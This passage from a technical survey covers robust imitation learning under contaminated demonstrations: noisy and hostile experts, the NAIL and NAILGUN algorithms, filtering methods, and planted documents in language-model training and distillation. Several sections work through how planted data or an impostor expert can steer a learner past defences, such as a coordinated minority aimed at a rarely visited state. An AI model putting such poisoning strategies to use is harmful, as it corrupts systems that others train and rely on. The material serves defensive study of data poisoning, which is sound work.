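Rohatgi and colleagues studied whether a different algorithm could be both fast and nearly as robust as the ρ-estimator. They considered autoregressive linear models, in which the probability of the next action is proportional to exp(θ · φ), where φ is a known list of numbers describing the history and the action, and θ is a list of weights to learn. Log loss is easy to minimize for these models.

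Their negative result relies on a cryptographic assumption about learning parity with noise. In this problem, the solver sees random bit strings, each labeled by whether a secret set of positions contains an odd or even number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The assumption is that no algorithm, even one given much more than polynomial time, can distinguish these labels from coin flips. If so, no polynomial-time learner can achieve a constant factor C for autoregressive linear models, or any factor up to exp((log H)^(1−c)) for a fixed c above zero, which grows more slowly than every positive power of H.

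The theorem applies even to learners that return a policy outside the class. It does not rule out a factor such as √H, which would be 10 instead of 100 for a 100-step task.

The theorem doesn't settle whether planted trajectories are just as hard. Its proof spreads a faint signal over all H steps, so the source differs slightly from the best candidate in many runs, whereas an attacker who plants trajectories changes a few runs completely. A fast algorithm for the narrower problem of planted trajectories wouldn't contradict the theorem.

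When there are only two possible actions, Rohatgi and colleagues have a partial solution. They divide the sequence into blocks of K steps and learn each block as a unit, using an efficiently computable version of the ρ-estimator. The factor is constant for each block, so it is of order H/K for the whole sequence. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed K, but the polynomial grows quickly with K. With H = 100, a target accuracy of 0.01 and the unknown constants set to 1, blocks of two steps need tens of billions of demonstrations, and blocks of ten need about 10⁷⁴.

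The table compares the methods for ε = 1% and H = 100. Constants are set to 1 except where the proof supplies one.

| Method | Factor C | C · ε (maximum possible distance: 2) | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, zero probabilities allowed | No limit | No guarantee | None, this is standard training |
| Log loss, all probabilities at least 0.0001 | H · log W = 921 | 9.2 | None, this is standard training |
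| Bounded score at each step | H = 100 | 1 | Non-convex search |
| Blocks of ten steps, two actions only | H/K = 10 | 0.1 | Impossible amounts of data |
| ρ-estimator | 68 | 0.68 | Min-max search over whole demonstrations |

### Language models

When a language model learns from text by behavioral cloning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the horizon is the length of the document. Fabricated transitions can't occur, because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. The state also contains the whole history, so a mixture of good and planted documents counts as the output of a single policy. The step from misspecification to contamination is exact for text as long as the planted documents are independent draws, though it takes some inference for driving.

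By the same arithmetic as in the snow example, one planted document in a thousand could in principle ruin a model trained on 1,000-token documents, but only if the model is too small to fit both the good and the planted documents. The theorems give only this worst case. A model with enough capacity learns the mixture and writes like the planted documents about as often as they occur in the data, so its squared distance from the clean source is at most about ε, whatever the document length.

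Rohatgi and colleagues also doubt that an approximation factor is the right measure for pre-training. Suppose the best available model differs from the source by a squared distance of 0.001 at each token, independently of the other tokens. The squared distance grows to 0.79 over 1,000 tokens and to 1.99 over 10,000, which is nearly the maximum, so even an approximation factor of 1 would guarantee almost nothing.

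Distillation, in which a small model learns from text written by a larger one (the teacher), looks more promising because the teacher's probabilities are available. For each document, Rohatgi and colleagues add the teacher's probability to the candidate's before taking the logarithm. A candidate's score on any document can then be at most log 2, or about 0.69, worse than the teacher's. This achieves a constant factor without searching over rivals, although the optimization may still be hard.

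The protection depends on the teacher having written all the documents. If someone else planted a document to which the teacher gives a probability of e⁻⁹²¹, adding that probability changes nothing, and a rival that reproduces the document still gains about 920 over a faithful copy of the teacher. The teacher's probabilities are then more useful as a filter for documents it is very unlikely to have written.

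## Experts who make random mistakes at every step

If an expert occasionally makes random mistakes, few long trajectories are free of errors, even when 99% of the recorded actions are correct. Sriraman and colleagues model this case with a noisy expert, where each action comes from a noise distribution ν with probability η. The learner observes only the noisy expert but has to match the clean one.

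### Recordings after the first slip

When the chance of a mistake at each step is η = 1%, 37% of 100-step runs contain no mistakes. That share falls to 0.7% for 500 steps and to one run in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. The rest of a run can still be useful after a mistake if the driver recovers, but not if the car stays in a ditch, where the clean expert never goes.

A learner that knows η and ν exactly can correct the log loss for the noise by mixing each candidate policy with ν, just as the expert's policy was mixed, and scoring the result. If the noise picks uniformly among twenty steering angles, a recorded swerve then has probability 0.0005 instead of zero under a candidate that never swerves, so the loss on that swerve is 7.6 instead of infinite. Minimizing the corrected loss finds a policy whose noisy runs resemble the noisy expert's, and the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions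 of runs shrinks like log|Π|/n, as it does with clean data.

But the finished learner drives without added noise, so its clean runs need to resemble the clean expert's. Sriraman and colleagues prove that

squared distance (clean runs) ≤ C · (1 + ηκ) / (1 − η)^(H+2) · squared distance (noisy runs)

κ is an upper bound on how much more often the noise chooses an action than the two policies do, counting only actions that at least one of the policies might take. For deterministic policies, κ is 1, and the learner needs up to 1/(1 − η)^(H+2) times as many demonstrations as with a clean expert, ignoring constants. At η = 1%, this factor is 2.8 for 100 steps and 155 for 500.

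A simple example shows that the exponential growth is real. A mountain road has 1,000 junctions, and two possible experts agree at all of them except the last, where one turns left and the other right. Any random mistake before the last junction is a wrong turn that puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the run. With 1,000 demonstrations and η = 1%, there is a 96% chance that no recording reaches the last junction. The learner then has to guess which way to turn there, even though it is given an exact description of the noise and the two experts differ in every clean run.

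For κ = 1 and 100 steps, the formal lower bound for all offline methods covers only learners that aim for an error below about 10⁻³². The junction example has no such restriction, because a learner that can't tell the two experts apart has a large error against at least one of them.

Slips also make it harder to identify experts who sometimes act at random. Suppose one driver never honks at a certain corner and another honks on 1% of visits. With clean data, a single honk rules out the first driver. If η is 10% and half of all slips are honks, the recordings contain honks on 5% of the first driver's visits and 5.9% of the second's. Telling these rates apart takes thousands of visits. Without a limit on κ, the number of demonstrations needed therefore grows with the square of the required accuracy, on top of the exponential factor.

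### Asking about states the learner reaches

When the learner chooses its own actions, the expert only suggests one at each step. Each suggestion is still wrong with probability η, but the learner doesn't have to follow it, so a wrong suggestion doesn't by itself cause a failure.

On the mountain road, the learner can ask the expert about the first junction on several runs, take the majority answer and move on to the second. Once it has learned the earlier junctions, it reaches the last one on every run, and the expert's answer there is right 99.5% of the time. A wrong answer no longer spoils the answers that follow.

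For this setting, Sriraman and colleagues compare the answers that the noisy expert gives with those that a noisy version of the learner would give in the same states. They prove that

squared distance (clean runs) ≤ C · (1 + ηκ) / (1 − η)² · squared distance (answers on the learner's states)

The horizon has disappeared from the factor. The table gives both factors for deterministic policies, without constants.

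| η | H | Runs without a slip | Factor for fixed recordings | Factor for questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 500 | 0.7% | 155 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.004% | 24,000 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.003% | 46,000 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 100 | 0.00000002% | 8 billion | 1.56 |

The questions are so valuable because the expert is noisy. With a clean expert, Foster and colleagues proved that questions can't improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case without further assumptions about the policy class or the task. DAgger, the older method that has the expert label the learner's states, has a better guarantee than the older analysis gives for cloning only if a single wrong action does little harm.

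### The NAIL algorithm

A small distance between the answers guarantees a good policy, but the learner still has to find such a policy. Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm for this called NAIL, which requires η and ν to be known:

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Mix the candidates, so that the probability of each action is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities. Drive one run with this mixture.
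3. Ask the noisy expert for an action at each of the H states on that run.
4. For each candidate, multiply together the probabilities that its noisy version gives to the H answers, take the H-th root, and multiply the candidate's weight by the result. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for n runs, then return the mixture from a randomly chosen run.

Suppose a rival policy differs from the clean expert at one of 100 states. When the expert answers correctly there, the clean expert's noisy version gives that answer a probability of 0.9905, and the rival's gives it 0.0005. The ratio is nearly 2,000, but its 100th root is only 1.08, so the rival's relative weight falls by about 7% per run. Taking the root slows learning, but the proof requires it. A mixture picks one of its members afresh at every step, so without the root it could fit the answers over a whole run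 worse than its members do on average.

The expected squared distance to the clean expert is then at most of the order of

H/(1 − η) · √(log|Π|/n)

This is polynomial in H but large. With a million candidates, 100 steps and η = 1%, reaching a squared distance of 0.1 takes about 14 million runs, ignoring constants. The comparable bound for fixed recordings, which also allows experts who act at random, is about 240,000 demonstrations. On these figures, NAIL's guarantee is better only for tasks longer than about 900 steps.

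No method can entirely remove the dependence on the horizon H for such experts. Sriraman and colleagues prove that some tasks require on the order of ηH/((1 − η)² · d²) runs to reach a regret of d, which is lower than NAIL's rate by about a factor of H. Another of their algorithms closes that gap by testing the candidates one at a time, but the number of runs it needs grows with the number of candidates, |Π|, instead of log|Π|. For a million candidates, that factor is 1,000,000 instead of about 14.

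### When the noise is unknown

If the learner doesn't know η and ν, answers, like recordings, may not be enough to identify the clean expert, and asking more questions doesn't help. Sriraman and colleagues again assume that the clean expert is deterministic and that the noise gives no action a probability above ρ. The candidates must also be deterministic, and the learner must know ρ and an upper bound α on the noise rate, with α(1 + ρ) < 1.

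Their algorithm for this case, NAILGUN, differs from NAIL in two ways. At each state it takes the action with the most weight behind it instead of drawing one at random. And for each answer that a candidate agrees with, it multiplies that candidate's weight by

r = √((1 − α)/(αρ))

With α = 1% and ρ = 5%, r is 44.5. If a rival differs from the expert at one state, a correct answer there divides the rival's relative weight by 44.5. A mistake that matches the rival multiplies that weight by 44.5, but this happens in at most one in 2,000 answers. On average, the relative weight falls to about 5% of its previous value after one run, compared with 93% under NAIL.

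The length of the task drops out because of the way the learner drives. If it takes a wrong action anywhere on a run, then at least half of the total weight belongs to policies that disagree with the expert somewhere on that run, and all of that weight is about to shrink. This can't happen often. Following the proof with a million candidates, the expected number of training runs that contain any mistake is at most

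2 · log|Π| / (√(1 − α) − √(αρ))² ≈ 29

however many runs there are and however long they last. The policy that NAILGUN returns after 1,000 runs therefore departs from the clean expert in at most 2.9% of runs on average. With a noise ceiling of 20%, the figure is 4.4%. On a 100-step task, however, those 1,000 runs involve 100,000 questions.

In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) had earlier found an exponential gap between learning from recordings and learning by asking the expert questions, in a more restricted setting. Their algorithm asks only when the policies that fit the expert's earlier answers might still differ on the best action. In a simulated pole-balancing task, it matched methods that ask at every step while asking far fewer questions.

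### Adding numbers with an unreliable teacher

NAIL and NAILGUN keep a separate weight for every candidate policy, which is impossible for a neural network. In their experiments, Sriraman and colleagues instead used gradient descent to bring the student's answers closer to the teacher's on text that the student had written. This resembles on-policy distillation (OPD), a common way of training one language model with feedback from another. They compared five methods:

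- Behavioral cloning trains on complete texts written by the noisy teacher.
- OPD-F samples text from the student, asks the teacher for the next token at each position, and trains the student to predict it.
- OPD-R also samples text from the student, but scores the student's tokens by the probability the teacher gives them.
- NAIL-F and NAIL-R use the same two kinds of feedback, but the student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling.

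The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing down every running sum. At each step, the teacher had a 20% chance of replacing the correct sum with a random digit. After the first visible error, all its later digits were random too. About 0.3% of its texts were free of errors.

NAIL-F and NAIL-R reached perfect accuracy. Behavioral cloning and both versions of OPD learned nothing, even after three million training examples. With a clean teacher, behavioral cloning learned fastest, as the theory predicts.

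The design of the task favors this outcome because the teacher's output is random after the first error, which is the worst case in the theory. The same rule applied to text written by the student, so a student that sampled a wrong digit received random feedback for the rest of the problem. This is why OPD-F stayed near chance even when the teacher's own noise rate was zero. Still, the result supports the idea that it matters a lot which states the teacher is asked about. The form of the feedback mattered less, since every mixture of the two NAIL objectives solved the task.

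Results were more mixed on shorter problems and at lower noise rates. Behavioral cloning sometimes learned faster with a little noise than with none, probably because the expert's mistakes exposed it to unusual states.

### A teacher with zero accuracy

The second task was GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, and the student was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million. The student solved 9.09% of the problems before training.

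Sriraman and colleagues added noise by raising the teacher's temperature, the number by which the model divides every possible token's score before turning the scores into probabilities. At temperature 1, the teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems. At temperature 4, improbable tokens became so common that its text often degenerated into random characters, and it solved 0%.

With the noisy teacher, behavioral cloning, OPD-F and OPD-R all ended at 0%, below the untrained student, while NAIL-R beat the untrained student. The paper is inconsistent about NAIL-F. The main text lists NAIL-R as the only method that remained effective, but the appendix reports that NAIL-F also rose above 9.09%. With the clean teacher, all four methods that used the student's own text beat behavioral cloning, and OPD-F and NAIL-F reached about 40%.

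A student can learn from a teacher that never gets an answer right because dividing every score by four doesn't change their order. The clean teacher's most likely token is still the noisy teacher's most likely token. NAIL-R uses the teacher's probabilities directly, so it can identify that token even if the teacher rarely samples it. Human experts who make mistakes don't supply such probabilities, so the closer analogy is NAIL-F, which uses only sampled tokens. It therefore matters that the paper is unclear about NAIL-F's result.

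Whole-answer accuracy is also a poor measure of a teacher's usefulness. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that a teacher given additional reinforcement learning was still useful on problems it couldn't solve, while a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student didn't help even on problems it solved every time.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, raise a more serious doubt about language-model evidence of this kind. They found that teachers' feedback on a student's final answers pointed in the wrong direction 30.6% of the time for a teacher with 4 billion parameters and 50.6% of the time for one with 235 billion. Yet training only on the texts with wrong feedback worked about as well as training on all of them. Using no teacher and applying a fixed penalty to the 20% of tokens that the student found least probable also worked about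 as well. Some of the gain on GSM-8K may therefore come from the student sharpening what it already knew. This explanation is less plausible for the addition task, where the students had no such knowledge to begin with.

### Experts who are less reliable in strange places

The guarantees for NAIL assume that the noise rate is the same in every state. But the expert has to answer questions about states that the learner reached by mistake, and people may answer less accurately there. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver who knows what to do on familiar roads but not in a rare emergency. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly assumes that language models get noisier feedback on text that the teacher would be unlikely to produce.

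NAILGUN tolerates a varying noise rate as long as the rate stays below the ceiling in every state the learner visits. Sekhari and colleagues use a weaker condition, based on the expert's confidence. They measure confidence by the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the expert's most likely answer and the runner-up. Their bounds get worse only if the margin is small in states that the noiseless expert would visit. For example, an expert that doesn't know what to do in a ditch doesn't weaken the guarantee if the noiseless expert would never drive into one.

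### Random slips compared with planted trajectories

On a 500-step task, an expert with an η = 1% chance of making a random mistake at each step spoils over 99% of the trajectories, which is more than any method for arbitrary contamination can tolerate. But these mistakes follow a rule that the learner can model. If the noise is known and the expert is otherwise deterministic, the learner can recover the clean policy from about 155 times as much data. An adversary who rewrites 1% of the trajectories leaves the other 99% untouched, but the changes follow no such rule.

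Modeling the noise does not protect against planted trajectories. In the earlier dataset of 990 ordinary demonstrations and ten planted snowy ones, the clean expert disagrees with 1,000 planted actions. A rival that copies the planted runs but gets the first action wrong on every ordinary run disagrees with only 990 actions. The noise-corrected log loss adds about 7.6 for every action that a deterministic policy would not take, so minimizing it selects the rival, just as minimizing plain log loss did.

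The exponential lower bound doesn't contradict guarantees for arbitrary corruption of state-action pairs, such as the one Liu and colleagues sought for Robust Behavior Cloning. Those guarantees cover random errors only in the record, not in the driving itself. When the expert actually slips on the mountain road, every pair recorded after the slip comes from the ditch. With η = 1% and 500 steps, only about 20% of all pairs come from states on the clean expert's route, and the other 80%, well above one half, are misleading.

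More data also helps against random mistakes, because some recordings will contain none and a learner will eventually collect enough of these. But an adversary who can edit 1% of pairs can alter every recording, no matter how many there are.

### If the expert is hostile

Asking the expert questions works because the expert's errors are random, but some of those errors can still be hostile. NAILGUN's proof only requires that each answer be correct with probability at least 1 − α and that no particular wrong answer have a probability above αρ. It therefore allows for a saboteur who can replace answers only at random moments but chooses the worst possible replacement every time. Even if every replacement gives the same wrong action (ρ = 1), the guarantee holds as long as the learner's upper bound on the replacement rate is below one half.

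A hostile expert who can also choose when to lie is much more dangerous. In the example of the two unmarked buttons, where one starts the car and the other floods the engine, such an expert can lie about the buttons on every run and answer honestly otherwise. Only one answer in 100 is false, but the learner floods the engine every time and loses all 100 points. More runs only make it more certain of the wrong button. Unlike someone who plants 1% of the recordings, this expert interferes with every run and can see what the learner has already learned before deciding where to lie.

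If someone other than the expert answers all 100 questions on a single run, NAILGUN can multiply the relative weight of a policy that agrees with the impostor by 44.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁵. If that policy differs from the clean expert at only one state on an ordinary run, reversing this takes about 100 runs answered by the real expert. An impostor who answers on slightly more than 1% of runs could therefore keep the wrong policy ahead indefinitely. Limiting each run's influence, as the ρ-estimator does for demonstrations, might prevent this, but NAILGUN's guarantee doesn't cover such a change, and Sriraman and colleagues leave corruption of whole trajectories to future work.

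## Methods that sort good demonstrations from bad

Many practical methods try to find the bad demonstrations and remove them or give them less weight, whereas limiting the influence of each demonstration protects a learner without identifying the bad ones. To judge quality, Noisy BC uses the learner's own earlier policy, RIL-Co uses a classifier, maximum-entropy methods use the agreement among demonstrations, and density-ratio methods compare each demonstration with a trusted reference set.

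### Trusting the learner's earlier policy

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, introduced Noisy BC, which Liu and colleagues later compared with Robust Behavior Cloning. It starts with plain behavioral cloning and then trains a new policy from scratch several times, weighting each recorded pair by the probability that the previous policy gave it:

maximize over π: Σ π_old(a|s) · log π(a|s)

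In each state, a flexible enough policy then gives an action a probability proportional to its share of the recordings times its weight. After m rounds, counting the first, the probability is proportional to the m-th power of the action's share. If 60% of the recordings in a state show the right action and 40% show one particular wrong action, five rounds raise the right action's probability from 60% to 88%. If the shares are reversed, the wrong action's probability rises from 60% to 88% instead.

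An early error can also reinforce itself when the right action is more common in the data. Suppose it outnumbers the wrong action 60 to 40, which is odds of 1.5, but the network shares parameters across states, and this halves the odds each time it trains. The first policy then has odds of 0.75, so it takes the right action 43% of the time. Weighting the data by this policy in the second round favors the wrong action, and the odds fall to 0.75², or 0.56. After five rounds the odds are 0.24, and the policy takes the right action only 19% of the time.

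Demonstrations of rare situations also lose weight. If the first policy gives an emergency stop a probability of 0.0001, the recording of that stop gets one ten-thousandth of full weight in the next round.

Sasaki and Yamashina assume that the expert errs at random steps with a small probability. They acknowledge that their method fits the wrong policy if the wrong actions form the higher peak in the data. This can happen even when wrong actions are a minority. Suppose 80% of the recordings in some state come from honest drivers and are spread evenly over five acceptable steering angles, 16% each, while the other 20% all show the same wrong angle. Five rounds raise the wrong angle's probability from 20% to 38%, and ten rounds to 65%.

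The experiments on simulated robots are consistent with this. In one test, the share of random actions ranged from 5% to 100% across the parts of the dataset, averaging just over half, and the learner still reached the expert's level on all three robots. The results were worst when the erring expert always took the same action.

Part of the gain comes from averaging five policies instead of using one. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, a single cloned policy averaged 0.20 across four robots, and an average of five cloned policies scored 0.44. Noisy BC scored 0.37 with a single policy and 0.75 with five.

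### A classifier that tolerates wrong labels

RIL-Co (Tangkaratt et al.) builds on adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's own behavior. The learner earns a reward for state-action pairs that the classifier classifies as demonstrations. If some demonstrations are bad, the classifier trains on wrong labels, and the learner earns rewards for copying non-experts.

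The remedy is to train the classifier with a symmetric loss. Let g be the classifier's score for a pair, positive if the pair looks like the expert's. The loss is ℓ(g) for pairs labeled "expert" and ℓ(−g) for pairs labeled "non-expert". A symmetric loss satisfies

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = c

for every z, where c is a constant. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z) does this with c = 1. The usual log loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), doesn't, since the sum is 1.39 at z = 0 and 5.01 at z = 5.

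Write E_E for an average over the expert's pairs and E_N for one over the non-expert's. With correct labels, the classifier would minimize

clean loss = E_E[ℓ(g)] + E_N[ℓ(−g)]

In reality, a share ε of the pairs labeled "expert" comes from non-experts. The pairs labeled "non-expert" also include a share κ of expert behavior, because a learner that improves acts more and more like the expert. The classifier therefore minimizes

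(1 − ε) · E_E[ℓ(g)] + ε · E_N[ℓ(g)] + κ · E_E[ℓ(−g)] + (1 − κ) · E_N[ℓ(−g)]

Symmetry lets us replace ℓ(g) with c − ℓ(−g) in the second term and ℓ(−g) with c − ℓ(g) in the third. Collecting terms gives

(1 − ε − κ) · clean loss + (ε + κ) · c

The last term doesn't depend on the classifier, so as long as κ is below 1 − ε, the classifier that is best on the contaminated data is also best on clean data.

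If all the pairs labeled "non-expert" came from the learner, it would stop improving once a fraction 1 − ε of its behavior was expert, because the first factor would then be zero. At that point, the learner would only have matched the contaminated mixture. RIL-Co therefore takes half of the "non-expert" pairs from bad demonstrations. This keeps κ at or below one half, so the factor stays positive as long as experts supply more than half of the data. With 40% bad data and a fully expert learner, the factor is 0.1, so the classifier's training signal is a tenth as strong as with correct labels.

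But the demonstrations aren't marked as good or bad, so RIL-Co labels them using the classifier's own scores, a technique called pseudo-labeling. It trains two classifiers that label data for each other, so that neither reinforces its own mistakes. If the labels are no better than chance, the "bad" half has the same composition as the whole dataset. The factor then falls to zero when the learner's behavior is 1 − ε expert, just as it would without the bad half.

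The theory also assumes that the learner's behavior is always a mixture of the expert's and the non-expert's. An untrained learner that drives in circles in a parking lot violates this assumption.

Tangkaratt and colleagues found their method more robust than earlier ones on simulated robots, with up to about 40% of the data coming from weaker, partly trained policies. Such policies do visibly worse than the expert, so pseudo-labeling is easier with them than with an attacker who closely imitates the expert. The learner needed 20 million steps in the environment. To take that many steps at ten per second, a real car would have to drive nonstop for 23 days, much of that time with a poor policy.

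### Keeping the demonstrations that agree

Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, give each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to M, the number of demonstrations that the learner is willing to trust. For any given weights, the method finds the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, that still matches the weighted demonstrations on a chosen list of features. It then picks the weights that make this entropy as low as possible:

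min over weights, max over π, of entropy(π)

The reasoning is that a bad demonstration contradicts the others and makes the combined behavior look more random.

*Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, a later robotics version by Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, turns this into a single minimization that looks for the M demonstrations and the policy that together have the lowest log loss. This solves the problem in the snow example, where ten planted demonstrations out of 1,000 were enough to make log loss select a disastrous rival. With M = 990, the minimization can leave out all ten planted runs when it scores the clean expert, whose loss falls from 9,210 to zero. When it scores the rival, it can leave out only ten of the 990 ordinary runs on which the rival errs, so the rival's loss stays above 9,000.

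However, the method requires the correct value of M. If the learner sets M = 990 and every demonstration is clean, it discards the ten that fit worst, which may be the only ones with snow or an emergency stop. The minimization is also non-convex, so the solver may miss the best set of weights.

In a small grid world, the method gave zero weight to both adversarial and random demonstrations. It did so for random ones even when they outnumbered the correct ones, because random behavior has high entropy regardless of its share of the data. On two simple control tasks, Mountain-Car and Acrobot, the method maintained its performance as Hussein and colleagues added adversarial demonstrations. Once adversarial demonstrations were in the majority, it did no better than the other methods, and all of them learned nearly random policies.

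In the robotics version, the adversarial demonstrations swap the expert's actions, for example pushing left wherever the expert would push right. These demonstrations are about the easiest kind of bad data to detect because they are wrong at every step.

An attacker can do better by being more consistent than the honest drivers. Suppose 700 honest drivers split evenly between two equally good roads, while 300 planted runs all take the left road and do something harmful later. The learner correctly sets M = 700. Dropping the planted runs leaves a loss of 0.69 per run at the fork, while dropping 300 of the honest runs that went right leaves only 0.26. The method therefore keeps every planted run unless the harmful actions add more loss than this saves.

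### Comparing with a trusted reference set

A trusted set adds information that the contaminated data can't supply. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use one to weight whole demonstrations. Ideally, the weight of a demonstration x would be the density ratio

w(x) = P(x) / P′(x)

where P is the clean distribution and P′ the contaminated one. Averaging the log loss with these weights gives the same result as averaging it over clean data. A demonstration that the expert could never produce has a weight of zero. If bad runs never look like clean ones, every clean run has a weight of 1/(1 − ε).

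The learner doesn't know either distribution, so the method, called Weighted BC, estimates the ratio in three steps:

1. Train a discriminator to tell trusted demonstrations from those in the main dataset, using equal numbers of each. Its output d(x) is the estimated probability that x is a trusted one.
2. Compute d(x)/(1 − d(x)) for each demonstration in the main dataset. Raise values below 0.001 to 0.001 and cut values above 2 to 2.
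3. Train a policy on the main dataset with ordinary log loss, multiplying each demonstration's loss by its weight.

Pandian and Baheri's theorem bounds the difference between the weighted loss and the true loss on clean data. The bound has one term for sampling error, one for discriminator errors and one for the bias from cutting off large and small weights. They describe the guarantee as independent of the contamination rate, ε, provided the upper limit on weights, C, is at least 1/(1 − ε).

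With C = 2, this condition holds only up to 50% contamination. Clean demonstrations need a weight of 2.5 at 60% contamination and 5 at 80%, and at 100% there are no clean demonstrations. Raising C would allow more contamination, but the bound multiplies the discriminator's error by (1 + C)², so it still depends on the contamination rate through C. This factor is 9 at C = 2 and 121 at C = 10, the value that 90% contamination requires.

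Even at C = 2 the bound is loose, because it also contains a factor for the largest possible log loss of a demonstration. This is 921 for a 100-step demonstration if the policy gives each recorded action a probability of at least 0.0001. If the discriminator's output is off by 0.01 on average, the bound grows by 83. By comparison, a policy that gives every recorded action a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 1 per demonstration.

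The method can still work in practice when the condition on C is violated. If the discriminator works perfectly, clean demonstrations have a weight of 2 and bad ones 0.001. Even at 80% contamination, the total weight of the clean demonstrations is then 500 times that of the bad ones.

### How much the trusted data explain

Pandian and Baheri tested contamination levels from 20% to 100% on four simulated robots. Weighted BC kept over 80% of its clean-data performance up to 60% contamination. At 100% action corruption on the "half cheetah", it scored more than 10,000 points, while plain cloning scored about 2,500.

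This last result is hard to explain. Every demonstration in the main dataset was corrupted, so a good discriminator would give them all about the same low weight. Multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, so the method should do about as well as plain cloning. The discriminator could favor demonstrations in which the noise happened to be small, but noise averages out over a long demonstration, so all of them should be about equally noisy. Pandian and Baheri state that the trusted set only guides the weights and doesn't train the policy.

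They also don't report how well a policy trained only on the trusted set performs, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the trusted data. The trusted set contained 20% of the expert trajectories, and cloning can do well on tasks like these with few clean recordings. At 100% contamination, the trusted set is the only source of clean information, so any real gain must come from it.

Most of the corruption was also random, and none of it was designed to fool the discriminator. Pandian and Baheri added Gaussian noise to actions or states, or shuffled the recorded next states. They also reversed the sign of positive rewards, which is not random but does not change the states and actions that cloning uses.

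An experiment in *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) allows a rough comparison with the trusted data alone. The method splits each demonstration into two or three parts and keeps only the parts that resemble a trusted set, based on how often they share state-action pairs and how far apart their paths are. It then trains a separate policy for each part of the task and chains them together. The method overrides a rejection if a demonstration's total reward is close to that of the trusted ones, so unlike ordinary imitation, it requires reward data.

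In a simulated moon landing, Dasgupta altered 30% to 90% of the demonstrations and 30% to 90% of the actions in each. Learning from the altered data gave scores as low as −549. When his method split demonstrations in half and rejected both halves, the score was always 268.76, presumably because the learner then had only the trusted set. When it rejected one half and kept the other, the scores averaged about 270, so the kept halves added almost nothing to the trusted set. Dasgupta expects that smart adversaries could get past his classifier with new attacks.

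### Recent filters for robot data

Robotics groups have developed many filters in the past two years, mostly to deal with clumsy or failed demonstrations. *TUCO* (2026) divides existing filters into those that judge a demonstration by its own properties and those that estimate how useful it is to a policy or a target task.

Smoothness is a popular property to measure, since skilled people tend to move smoothly. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports a 16% higher success rate on one task after keeping only the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their motion. A smooth motion can still go to the wrong place, and the paper notes that its metric doesn't capture every aspect of a good demonstration.

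*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven filters on a simulated task in which an arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. In 40% of the demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object. Plain cloning on all the demonstrations succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 63% for cloning on clean data alone. The best filter, which compares each demonstration with its nearest neighbors, raised success to 48%.

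The smoothness filter ranked a clean demonstration above a defective one in only 24% of comparisons, so it systematically ranked defective demonstrations higher. A filter that detects outliers in the actions ranked the clean demonstration higher in 97% of comparisons when the defects were shaky or shortened movements, but in only 54% when the gripper opened early. Bedi chose the defects partly to expose the weaknesses of filters that use only actions. Each experiment was run only three times.

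A follow-up, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), found almost no correlation between how well a filter detected bad demonstrations and how well the resulting policy performed. One filter reportedly raised the success rate from 3% to 90%. But each filter kept 60 of 80 demonstrations, and only 16 of the 80 were clean, so at least 73% of the kept data were still defective. It's unclear how training on this data could produce a 90% success rate.

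Filters that estimate usefulness can use more information. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares the training gradient of each recorded pair with the gradients of trusted pairs. A pair's score, between −1 and 1, measures how closely its gradient aligns with that of the best-matching trusted pair, and demonstrations are ranked by their average score. With ten trusted demonstrations, this improved the success rate of policies trained on a dataset of 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in a bin. But the average hides brief errors, because a single wrong step out of 100 can lower it by at most 0.02.

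*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead runs the trained policy, records its successes and failures, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to them. This could expose a demonstration that looks competent but causes failures, if those failures occur during evaluation. A situation that arises in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of never arising in 50 evaluation runs.

All three research teams tested their methods on failed, low-quality or artificially damaged demonstrations, but not against an attacker who designs demonstrations to pass the filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, argues that developers must test every defense against attackers who adapt to it.

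### A coordinated minority

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 driving demonstrations are planted. They match the expert's except at a railroad crossing, where the expert stops but the car in the planted runs drives straight on. Only one step in each planted run is wrong, so 0.1% of all pairs are bad.

If every run includes the crossing, the planted runs make up 10% of the recordings there. Noisy BC reduces the probability of driving on from 10% to about 0.002% in five rounds. Maximum-entropy weighting with M = 900 drops the planted runs, unless some honest runs are harder to predict. Weighted BC can also learn to distinguish the planted runs, since every trusted demonstration shows a stop. RIL-Co is less certain to work, because its pseudo-labels must identify 100 wrong pairs among 100,000. If they don't, the learner still drives on about 10% of the time.

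A smarter attacker picks a crossing that few honest drivers reach. Suppose only 50 of the 900 honest runs include it, while all 100 planted runs do, so two thirds of the runs through that crossing are planted. Plain cloning then drives on at the crossing 67% of the time, and Noisy BC does so 97% of the time.

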